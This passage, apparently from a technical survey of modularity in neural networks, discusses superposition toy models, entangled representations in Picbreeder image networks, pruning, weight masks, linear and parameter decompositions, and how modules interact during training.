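Those parity networks could have divided into separate parts, because the two families of tasks used different input bits. Some researchers think gradient descent normally produces this kind of overlap. If they are right, one can infer little about the parts of a network from a list of the skills in the data, and a deep network may have no modules for a theory of learning to describe.

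### Why features share neurons

One explanation is that sharing neurons lowers the loss. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that compresses n features into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer.

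With five features and two hidden values, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

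The smallest case, two equally important features and one hidden neuron, shows why. The network can ignore the second feature, with W = [1, 0], and always guess its average value. Or it can store both features, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3.

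Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are present. If each is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other, the expected loss is p²/3 with sharing and p/3 − p²/4 without it.

| Chance that each feature is present | Loss if the network ignores one feature | Loss if the features share the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
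| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7 (about 57%). If errors on the second feature matter only a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 16%, because sharing also causes errors on the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, representing it in a shared neuron and giving it its own neuron, as their own calculation predicted.

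The ReLU is essential because it removes the negative value that each feature causes in the other's output. Without it, each feature would interfere with the other whenever it appeared, and sharing would never be better than ignoring one of them.

Networks can also compute with neurons that several features share. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present 1% of the time, some neurons served one feature and others served several, and at 0.1% every neuron served many.

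### Separate skills are the cheapest to overlap

In this model, two features that never occur together can share a neuron without raising the loss. The separate skills that the quantization model describes are therefore good candidates for superposition, since a network rarely uses two of them at once.

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they changed which features occurred together. Networks tended to represent features in opposite directions if they never occurred together, and at right angles if they always did. In one experiment, a network had to fit two sets of ten features into ten hidden dimensions, and the features in each set always occurred together. The network gave each set ten nearly perpendicular directions, so features overlapped with those in the other set but very little with those in their own.

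Defenders of modules can reply that superposition is compatible with modules defined by directions. Elhage and colleagues themselves suggest that a trained network may be noisily simulating a larger, sparser one in which every feature has its own neuron. Modules could exist in that larger network even if each real neuron serves many purposes. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) supports the reply in principle by showing how to run large, sufficiently sparse logical circuits entirely in superposition.

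But the reply can fail, as the experiment with two sets shows. Ten perpendicular directions span a ten-dimensional space, so both sets occupy the same subspace, and removing that subspace to disable one set would also disable the other. One can still tell the sets apart by when they are active. Defining modules as subspaces helps only if different modules occupy largely different subspaces, which the toy model does not guarantee.

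Overlap may occur in a network's weights as well as its activations. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses the term "circuit superposition" for subnetworks that share parameters. It argues that real networks probably have circuit superposition because they could fit fewer circuits if each one needed entirely separate parameters.

Features in the toy model also affect one another during training. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

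Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The value is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and ½ for each member of an opposite pair. In a network with many features, these values jumped and some features swapped places when the loss suddenly dropped during training. A drop in loss can therefore come from rearranging several features rather than adding one.

Penalizing hidden activity removes superposition in the toy models, but it raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expect the increase to be large for language models, which have many rare features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that changing the strength of weight decay changes the amount of superposition in a similar toy model.

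### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks are usually entangled even when they have enough neurons for an unentangled solution. If so, a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation. The paper's "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that conventional gradient descent tends to split single concepts into disconnected pieces (fracture) and make independent behaviours interfere with one another (entanglement). The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and separate concepts stay separate.

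Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and connections of the networks that made them. Over many generations this produced recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

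Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performed the same computation. They then trained a network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's skull looked identical to the evolved one. The architecture could also represent the tidy solution, because the evolved network was one possible setting of its weights.

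Each network takes a position in the picture as input, so a hidden neuron's activity at every position can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons showed irregular, asymmetric patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

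The other test was to vary one weight at a time and watch how the picture changed. In the evolved networks, single weights could open the skull's mouth, close one eye or swing the apple's stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. Even a weight that controlled the apple's size changed its stem. Networks that used only ReLU activations had similarly disorganised patterns.

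These are judgements by eye on three pictures, although Kumar and colleagues published all the weight sweeps so that others could check their selection. The difference in entanglement is also more relevant to modularity than the difference in fracture. A fractured network with two separate mechanisms for the same skill is inefficient, but each mechanism could still be a module.

One objection is that the trained networks might look tidy in another basis, a different choice of axes for each layer's activation space. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a limited way. Redrawing the skull network's activity along its principal components made it look slightly more organised, but still far less so than the evolved network. They also changed weights along random directions, and only the evolved network produced meaningful variations. The random-direction test doesn't rule out a better basis, because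 a random direction would usually mix any useful directions that exist.

The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. People chose the evolved pictures for their appeal, with no fixed target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues think this order matters because later features could build on the symmetry. They cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced networks much more bloated than the originals. Training towards a single fixed target may therefore contribute more to the entanglement than gradient descent itself.

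The entanglement might also depend on the size of the starting weights. The trained networks started from a standard random initialisation, whereas AGF and the other staged theories require weights close to zero. In modular addition, a two-layer network that started with weights close to zero did separate into groups. This experiment does not test whether smaller starting weights would make the skull network less entangled.

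### Whether more data or different training helps

The image networks are tiny, and each learned only one picture. For a network that had to draw thousands of skulls, learning symmetry once might be easier than memorising both halves of every skull. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave testing it to future work.

The paper also offers evidence from larger models, but only about their behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it lacked a single mechanism for addition. GPT-4 answered correctly, but it could have done so by unifying its mechanisms or by acquiring more separate ones. Correct outputs cannot settle which, because networks can produce the same output with very different internal structure, as the skull networks do.

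In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent could find tidier solutions with a different architecture. They trained a network on one picture, removed one neuron from each pair with very similar activity patterns, retrained the network and repeated the process. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns.

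Each network's score was the share of its remaining weights that could be changed slightly with the picture still showing the same object, as judged by a vision-language model. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while similarity-based pruning always scored above zero, so which connections remained mattered more than how many. The score also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each picture and falling quickly on either side. However, a weight that hardly affects the picture would also count towards the score, so the score measures robustness as well as organisation.

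Do and colleagues also report that fitting three pictures in one network destroyed the tidy structure, even with the same pruning. This is evidence against the idea that more outputs automatically help. But it does not show what would happen with many skulls, which would share a common structure for the network to discover.

A more direct remedy is to reward regular patterns during training. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the first network's hidden activity and reconstruct it. The first network then minimises

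task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. They rescale the activity before compressing it, so the network can't lower the penalty simply by making its activations smaller. On the butterfly, this produced visibly more regular patterns with almost the same output.

They also trained transformers on division modulo 97. Such networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, a typical run fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. Adding the best version of the penalty cut the median number of steps needed to solve new examples about twelvefold, based on eight runs of each kind.

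Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both this paper and the original hypothesis, so its results amount to a concession that gradient descent can learn more orderly representations. The results also support the claim that gradient descent does not reliably do so unaided. A regular representation is not necessarily modular, though, because a pattern can be easy to compress and still serve several sub-tasks.

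### Pruning a network to keep one skill

Removing parts of a network tests functional modularity more directly than looking at its patterns. If a skill belongs to particular neurons, deleting all the others should preserve that skill and remove the rest. Michaud and colleagues tried this on the parity networks with two families of tasks, each containing three simple tasks and a composite task. These networks had two hidden layers.

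They scored each neuron by how much the loss on the first composite task changed when they removed it:

s = |E[L(network) − L(network without the neuron)]|

They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first, then trained the network briefly on that task to repair the damage. The training was too short for the network to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

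In many networks, the second composite task also partly survived. After Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping accuracy on the first task at 98%, a little more training could recover some performance on the second. But the results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure removed the second task completely. Gradient descent can therefore produce separable skills on these tasks, but not reliably.

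A penalty on each neuron's total weight, called group lasso, made the skills easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained the network with this penalty for 10,000 more steps on the first composite task alone. They could then delete more neurons, and performance on the second task never recovered. This shows that training can concentrate a skill in fewer neurons, but not that the skills were separate beforehand, because the extra training gave the network no reason to keep the second one.

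They then tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to one that only predicts Python code. Testing every part separately would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate each part's importance. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and 20% of the dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that skip connections carry from layer to layer. Removing the parts that seemed least important worked better at first than removing parts at random. But after 5,365 steps of further training on Python, the model pruned by estimated importance had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

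Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model has no clear division between "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none their method can identify. The evidence is weaker than the near-identical losses make it seem. Thousands of training steps may have rebuilt whatever the random pruning destroyed, and predicting Python code is hardly a single skill, since it draws on many general abilities. The estimated effects of removing residual stream dimensions were also almost uncorrelated with the true effects (0.05 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.80 for neurons).

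There is also little reason to expect a skill to line up with single dimensions of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, these dimensions have no special status, much like the hidden neurons of a linear network. Llama's activation function acts on each neuron separately, so failing to find a skill in particular neurons is more informative than failing to find it in single dimensions of the residual stream. But superposition would produce the same failure even if each skill had its own set of directions.

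Non-local skills may be separable in another basis, but this remains a proposal for these networks because Michaud and colleagues removed neurons and individual dimensions without searching for better directions. The parity networks would suit a test because their tasks are known exactly. One could look for the subspace that the first composite task uses, as researchers have done for sub-tasks in other networks, then remove it and check whether the network can still perform the second task.

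## Where modules have been found in trained networks

Michaud and colleagues looked for separate skills in individual neurons and often failed to find them. Other researchers have looked for modules in a network's wiring, in sets of weights, in directions in activation space and in the parameters as a whole. They have reached different answers and used different standards for what counts as a module.

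### Groups in the wiring

One approach treats a trained network as a graph, in which each neuron is a vertex and each connection is an edge whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, divided the neurons of such graphs into groups X₁ to Xₖ and scored each division with the normalised cut:

n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

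Here cut(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume vol(Xᵢ) adds up the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so it counts connections inside the group twice. A group with internal connections of total strength 9 and outgoing connections of total strength 2 contributes 2/20, or 0.1, to the score, and a low score means high structural modularity.

Finding the exact best division takes too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to place strongly connected neurons near one another, then groups nearby neurons.

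Their networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They trained each network on small images, then pruned it until only 10% of its weights remained. They divided its neurons into four groups and compared the score of this division with the scores of 320 random networks, made by shuffling the weights within each layer. A network that scores better than all 320 is more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same weights. The table gives average scores for ten networks of each kind.

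| Training images | Dropout | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

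Dropout made the networks more modular. Filan and colleagues had expected the opposite, because dropout encourages a neuron to draw on many others in case some are switched off, which should spread connections out. Qian and colleagues' later work on noise that grows with activity may explain the result.

The differences are reliable but small. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a group's connections that lead out of it, so an n-cut of 1.84 corresponds to 46%. Filan and colleagues describe the networks as "still rather monolithic".

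The groups also need not correspond to sub-tasks. Ten networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels were all more clustered than their shuffled versions, with an average score of 1.88. Most networks that failed to learn their random labels were not. Clustering therefore seems to result from learning, but random labels contain no sub-tasks for the groups to specialise in. Filan's group later replaced this paper with two others, one of which also took account of correlations between neurons' activity.

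### Weights that serve one sub-task

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber chose a sub-task and searched for the weights responsible for it. They examined weights instead of neurons because several computations can pass through the same neuron using different weights.

The method trains a network on the whole task and then freezes its weights. Each weight gets a number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). The probabilities start at 0.9. Each step draws a random mask that keeps only some of the weights, runs the masked network on the sub-task alone, and then adjusts the lᵢ to reduce the loss plus a penalty on keeping weights. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

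Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. A single adding mechanism could have served both, but training produced two largely separate copies of the mechanism. When the researchers identified and deleted the weights for the first sum in a recurrent network, accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. In a feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%.

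These networks specialised, but they did not reuse what they had learned. When a network instead had to add or multiply the same two numbers, the masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers. Sharing therefore depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation.

This seems to conflict with the neural race, in which shared pathways grow fastest. But researchers set the gates by hand in that theory, so the network never has to learn to send different inputs through the same weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that having to learn this routing prevents reuse, because the weights that route information also transform it.

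They also found specialised weights in image classifiers. They trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, which removed any weights that only that class needed. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while the other classes were barely affected. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified them as birds or ships, which often share a blue background.

Some weights were specialised for particular combinations of words rather than for general skills. In the SCAN dataset, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all the commands, then trained masks on subsets that still contained enough information to work out every rule. The masked networks did badly on the remaining commands, so the masks had removed weights specific to the combinations in those commands.

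A mask that works is weak evidence by itself, because mask training can find subnetworks that perform well even in untrained networks with random weights. Deleting the selected weights and testing what remains, as in the experiment with two sums, gives stronger evidence.

### Two halves with few links

Béna and Goodman, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared wiring with function directly. They used an earlier version of their two-part network for choosing between handwritten digits, with 100 neurons in each half, and measured how far each half specialised in its own digit. No single measure was satisfactory, so they used three:

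- **Retraining.** Each half sends its output through a bottleneck of five neurons. After the main training, they retrained only the weights after the bottleneck to report one particular digit. Five neurons can carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image. Without the bottleneck, retraining worked well even when the weights inside the half were random, so it would have revealed nothing about what the half had learned.
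- **Masks.** They trained a mask that kept 5% of the weights for recognising one digit, then counted how many were in each half.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar a half's activity remained.

If a measure gives M₁ for a half's own digit and M₂ for the other digit, the half's specialisation is (M₁ − M₂)/(M₁ + M₂). This is 0 if the half treats both digits alike and 1 if it is completely specialised.

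As in their later network, specialisation became strong only as the structural score Q neared its maximum of 0.5. The retraining and correlation measures began to rise once Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction. The mask measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4.

Specialisation became clear on all three measures only when about 1% of each half's connections led to the other half. In Filan and colleagues' pruned networks, more than 40% of each group's connections, weighted by strength, led outside the group. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but such weak grouping is poor evidence that the groups specialise.

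### Directions in activation space

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have confused a lack of specialised neurons with a lack of separate computations. A network whose neurons are not specialised may still separate its computations by using different directions in activation space.

To test this for two functions A and B, they multiply a layer's activations h by a square matrix T and divide the result into three blocks:

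Th = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block should serve function A and the second function B, while the third holds everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what T is allowed to do:

- **Unit-level:** T only reorders the neurons, so A and B must use different neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** T can also rotate the space, so A and B can use any two perpendicular sets of directions.
- **Linear:** T can be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others, so the two sets of directions need not be perpendicular.

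Each level includes the one before it. To illustrate the difference, suppose function A reads x₁, function B reads x₁ + x₂, and the activations are (3, 1), so A receives 3 and B receives 4. Removing the first direction by an ordinary perpendicular projection leaves (0, 1), which disables A but also reduces B's value to 1. A linear decomposition can instead change the activations to (0, 4), which disables A and leaves B's value at 4.

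For recurrent networks trained on known tasks, Saha and colleagues learn T by requiring a linear readout of z_A to perform task A and a linear readout of z_B to perform task B. For pretrained image and language models, they learn T from pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. Training T brings each pair together in the block for the shared property and pushes other inputs apart.

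They tested the recurrent networks by ablation. At every time step, they set one block to zero, converted the result back with T⁻¹ and let the network continue. Two functions are separable if removing each block impairs its own function but not the other, a pattern that neuroscientists call a double dissociation. The double dissociation index (DDI) is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if this is negative.

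In one experiment, ten networks with 256 tanh neurons received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicating which one to report. The table gives their accuracy with a linear decomposition, where chance is 50%.

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

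The DDI is about 0.28, which is high given that accuracy could fall by only about 37 percentage points before reaching chance. Unit-level and orthogonal decompositions scored close to zero. The last row shows that performance on both tasks also depended on activity outside the two blocks.

Other recurrent networks learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks that had little in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger.

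| Decomposition | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned reordering of the neurons raised the unit-level result for tanh only to 0.08. The best linear decomposition can't be worse than the best orthogonal one, so the lower linear score for softplus must come from imperfect training of T. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, never gives negative activity, and under this condition Dorrell and colleagues' theory can favour separate neurons. Tanh can give negative activity, and earlier researchers had considered the tanh networks non-modular.

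For image models, the two functions were content and style. Saha and colleagues redrew photographs in the styles of different paintings, so that they could match images by scene or by style, and then compared each image's nearest neighbours in the two blocks. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, reordering the neurons barely separated content from style. With a linear decomposition, nearest neighbours shared a style 16.1 times as often in the style block as in the content block, and shared a scene 5.3 times as often in the content block as in the style block. With orthogonal decompositions, these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6. Most other architectures gave similar results, but in the ResNet family both ratios stayed below 1.3.

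In language models, the functions were syntax and meaning. In a linear decomposition of GPT-2 XL, the syntax block was about 18 times as accurate as the meaning block at finding a sentence with the same grammatical structure, and the meaning block was nearly five times as accurate as the syntax block at finding a paraphrase. Reordering neurons did not separate the two functions. The result for meaning is less striking because paraphrases often share words.

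The evidence from image and language models is also of a weaker kind, because finding neighbours shows that a block contains information about a property but not that the model uses the block. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of each signal well, yet removing these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that image and language models need a similar test, such as checking whether removing the content block impairs object recognition.

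### Whether a flexible map finds modules anywhere

A linear change of coordinates T can nearly always separate two functions that read different linear combinations of a layer's activations, as in the example with x₁ and x₁ + x₂. One can use the readouts as the new coordinates and set either to zero without changing the other. This fails only if a readout for one function is a linear combination of the other readouts, or if the readouts are so nearly parallel that T would have to stretch the space too much. Linear modularity therefore means very little for two linear readouts from a single layer.

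Ablations in recurrent networks are more demanding because the network has to keep computing after each one. If both tasks depend on the same dynamics, disrupting those dynamics should harm both, whatever coordinates T uses. Saha and colleagues confirmed this with overlapping tasks. They tried to separate a comparison of two stimuli from the same comparison with a delay, and from a version in which the network also had to ignore distracting stimuli. The highest DDI for any linear decomposition was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

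They also tested whether the flexibility of T was enough to create modules in the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average DDI of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. When they learned new maps after shuffling the correct answers, the average was 0.01.

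Shuffling the content and style labels had the same effect in Swin-Base, where the ratios fell to about 1. In a further control, an attempt to separate the exact content of a digit's image from the digit's category failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the category.

These controls show that the method cannot split every representation in every way. However, shuffled labels are an easy test, because they leave the map nothing consistent to learn. None of the controls uses an untrained network, so the results for image models do not show that training created the separation. Some of the learned maps for images also had condition numbers of around 10,000, so they stretched one direction 10,000 times as much as another. Such a map can make a weak style signal dominate the distances between images, even if the model hardly responds to it.

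The method is also limited for networks in superposition, because its blocks cannot overlap and so together can have no more dimensions than the layer has neurons. That is enough for two functions, but perhaps not for the thousands of skills that a language model might have.

### Components of the parameters

Parameter decomposition avoids this limit by dividing the weights instead of the activations. It treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components, each meant to implement one mechanism. A component can span several layers, and there can be more components than neurons. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that if gradient descent encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

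*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains components to add up to the network's original parameters, while using as few of them as possible on any input. It also keeps each component simple, meaning confined to few layers and to low-rank matrices. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others.

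Tests of the method used networks whose mechanisms were already known. In the toy model of superposition with five features and two hidden values, the method found five components, one per feature, whereas a singular value decomposition of the same weight matrix could find at most two. Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). The method found a component for each function, even though each function used several neurons and each neuron contributed to several functions. It could still do so when the neurons were spread over two layers.

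This version was hard to use because each component required as much memory as the whole network and researchers had to choose k in advance. The components were also about 10% too small in the toy model of superposition, and in the 100-function network some of them partly computed a second function.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized components with smaller ones by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices u_c v_cᵀ. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) would describe each of these matrices as reading the activity along one direction, v_c, and writing the result along another, u_c.

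For every input, a small auxiliary network assigns each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes these values towards zero. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece can therefore have zero importance only if the output stays the same with all, part or none of it, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5 and shows that the pieces were wrongly treated as unimportant.

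In the toy models of superposition, the stochastic method's pieces matched the true directions almost perfectly, and their average size was within about 3% of the correct value. The method also corrected an earlier result for the 100-function network. The attribution-based method had divided the output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that acted together on almost every input, which makes them a single component that all the functions share. Bushnaq and colleagues think the original division was an artefact of a poor choice of k, which would mean that decomposition methods can produce convincing modules that do not exist.

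### Parameter decomposition in a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It also made the test harder by using both random masks and adversarial masks, which are optimised to damage the output as much as the importance values allow.

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and a typical position in a text needed 205 of them. In a separate comparison, providing up to eight times as many pieces did not increase the number used. Methods that decompose activations, by contrast, kept finding more features as their capacity grew, by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

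Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to opening brackets. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. One pair of pieces made heads across a whole layer attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction stopped all of those heads from doing so. A search for modules among individual heads would have split this mechanism up.

The decomposition is only partly faithful to the model. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output survived moderate attacks, but an adversary with 160 optimisation steps destroyed it. Pieces that the method rates as unimportant can therefore still matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable.

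The choice of test also affects how large a mechanism appears to be. In one example where the model has to close an angle bracket, 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly when researchers removed all the others, but the same 14 failed completely against adversarial masks. For a similar bracket prediction, a set chosen with adversarial masks contained 162 pieces.

They also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They took a piece that responded to the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it wrote to, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The piece was separate enough for the edit to work, but not perfectly isolated, because the edit also had side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer near the emoticons but more in other text.

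These pieces are smaller than modules, since each belongs to one weight matrix and even closing a bracket takes many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster pieces into larger components but rarely needed it, because most pieces made sense individually. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses a small part of its parameters at a time than that those parts form modules. The method also assumes this sparseness, but the assumption could have failed. In a network that used all its parameters at once, the method would have kept most of the pieces or reproduced the output badly.

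### Why no measure is agreed

Measures based on wiring can count connections that do nothing. For example, the normalised cut ignores biases, so it counts all the connections of a ReLU neuron even if the neuron's bias keeps it permanently inactive. The score also depends on the number of groups chosen. A single group containing the whole network has no outgoing connections, so it scores zero, the best possible value.

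Measures based on activity have a different problem. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much you can learn about one variable from another, can be high between parts that never communicate. Suppose a network uses two separate mechanisms to count the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast shadows, so the activity in one mechanism predicts the activity in the other.

Correcting for the shared input can underestimate how much parts of a network communicate. Suppose one part factorises a number and sends the factors to another part. The input already determines the factors, so the message formally contains no information once the input is known, even though the second part could not work without it. The 2022 project that failed to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina result instead proposed replacing the first part's activity with values from other inputs and measuring how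 the second part responds. The project had not yet tried this on real networks.

Ablation intervenes on the network, but a double dissociation test can't distinguish entanglement from reuse. A network that learns to compare stimuli with and without a delay might use one comparison module for both tasks. Removing that module would damage both, so the DDI would be close to zero, as it would be if the computations were entangled. The two copies of addition that Csordás and colleagues found would score well on the same test, although reusing one copy would be the better modular design. A good measure would identify the parts of a network and the tasks that depend on each part.

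A test for modules would also need to allow the right amount of freedom in choosing the parts of the network to compare. Looking only at individual neurons misses the separation in tanh networks, while allowing any linear map guarantees some separation. The allowed choices should match what the rest of the network can use, which differs between a linear readout, a ReLU layer and a recurrent network. Because some separation can arise automatically, controls are essential, including untrained networks and tasks known to overlap.

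All these measures describe a network at one moment, usually after training. Two subspaces that are cleanly separated at the end of training may have influenced each other for most of the time they were forming.

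## Whether modules learn independently of one another

The two-layer theory applies to each module only if the modules influence one another weakly during training. How weak that influence must be depends on whether the modules run in parallel or take one another's outputs as inputs.

### Modules side by side

Suppose two modules add their outputs, and each one is a fixed feature multiplied by an amplitude that training adjusts:

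f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x)

The target is φ₁ + φ₂, so both amplitudes should reach 1. Each feature has unit norm, meaning that E[φ²] = 1, and their overlap is c = E[φ₁φ₂]. The residual is (1 − a₁)φ₁ + (1 − a₂)φ₂. Gradient flow changes a₁ at a rate equal to the average of φ₁ times the residual:

da₁/dt = (1 − a₁) + c(1 − a₂)

When c = 0, the second term disappears and each amplitude evolves independently. When c = 0.5 and both amplitudes start at zero, the initial drive on a₁ is 1.5 instead of 1, because the first feature can also reduce part of the second feature's error. Overlap can also disturb a module that has finished learning. If a₂ is already 1 when a₁ starts from zero, a₂ rises to about 1.19 before returning to 1, because it temporarily compensates for the missing first feature.

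The same reasoning applies to modules with many weights. Suppose module 1 has weights θ₁ and should supply the part y₁ of the target, while module 2 should supply y₂. If they share no weights, then

dθ₁/dt = E[(y₁ − f₁)∇f₁] + E[(y₂ − f₂)∇f₁]

The first term is module 1's own learning problem, and the second is interference from module 2. Module 1 learns independently if the interference is zero, or small compared with the first term, throughout training. The interference is zero if module 2's error is uncorrelated with every change that module 1's weights can make to its output, as with the frequency groups in modular addition. Shared weights, like those in the race between pathways, would also make the modules depend on each other.

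Kunin and colleagues' AGF algorithm can handle some overlap because it recalculates the residual after each drop. If a₂ stayed near zero while a₁ grew, a₁ would settle at 1.5 and then fall back to 1 as a₂ grew, and AGF could predict both steps. Its predictions become unreliable when overlapping modules change at the same time.

### Modules in series

In a deep network, one module's output can be another's input. Suppose the first module multiplies a feature by a, the second multiplies the result by b, and the product should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − ab)², which gives

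da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

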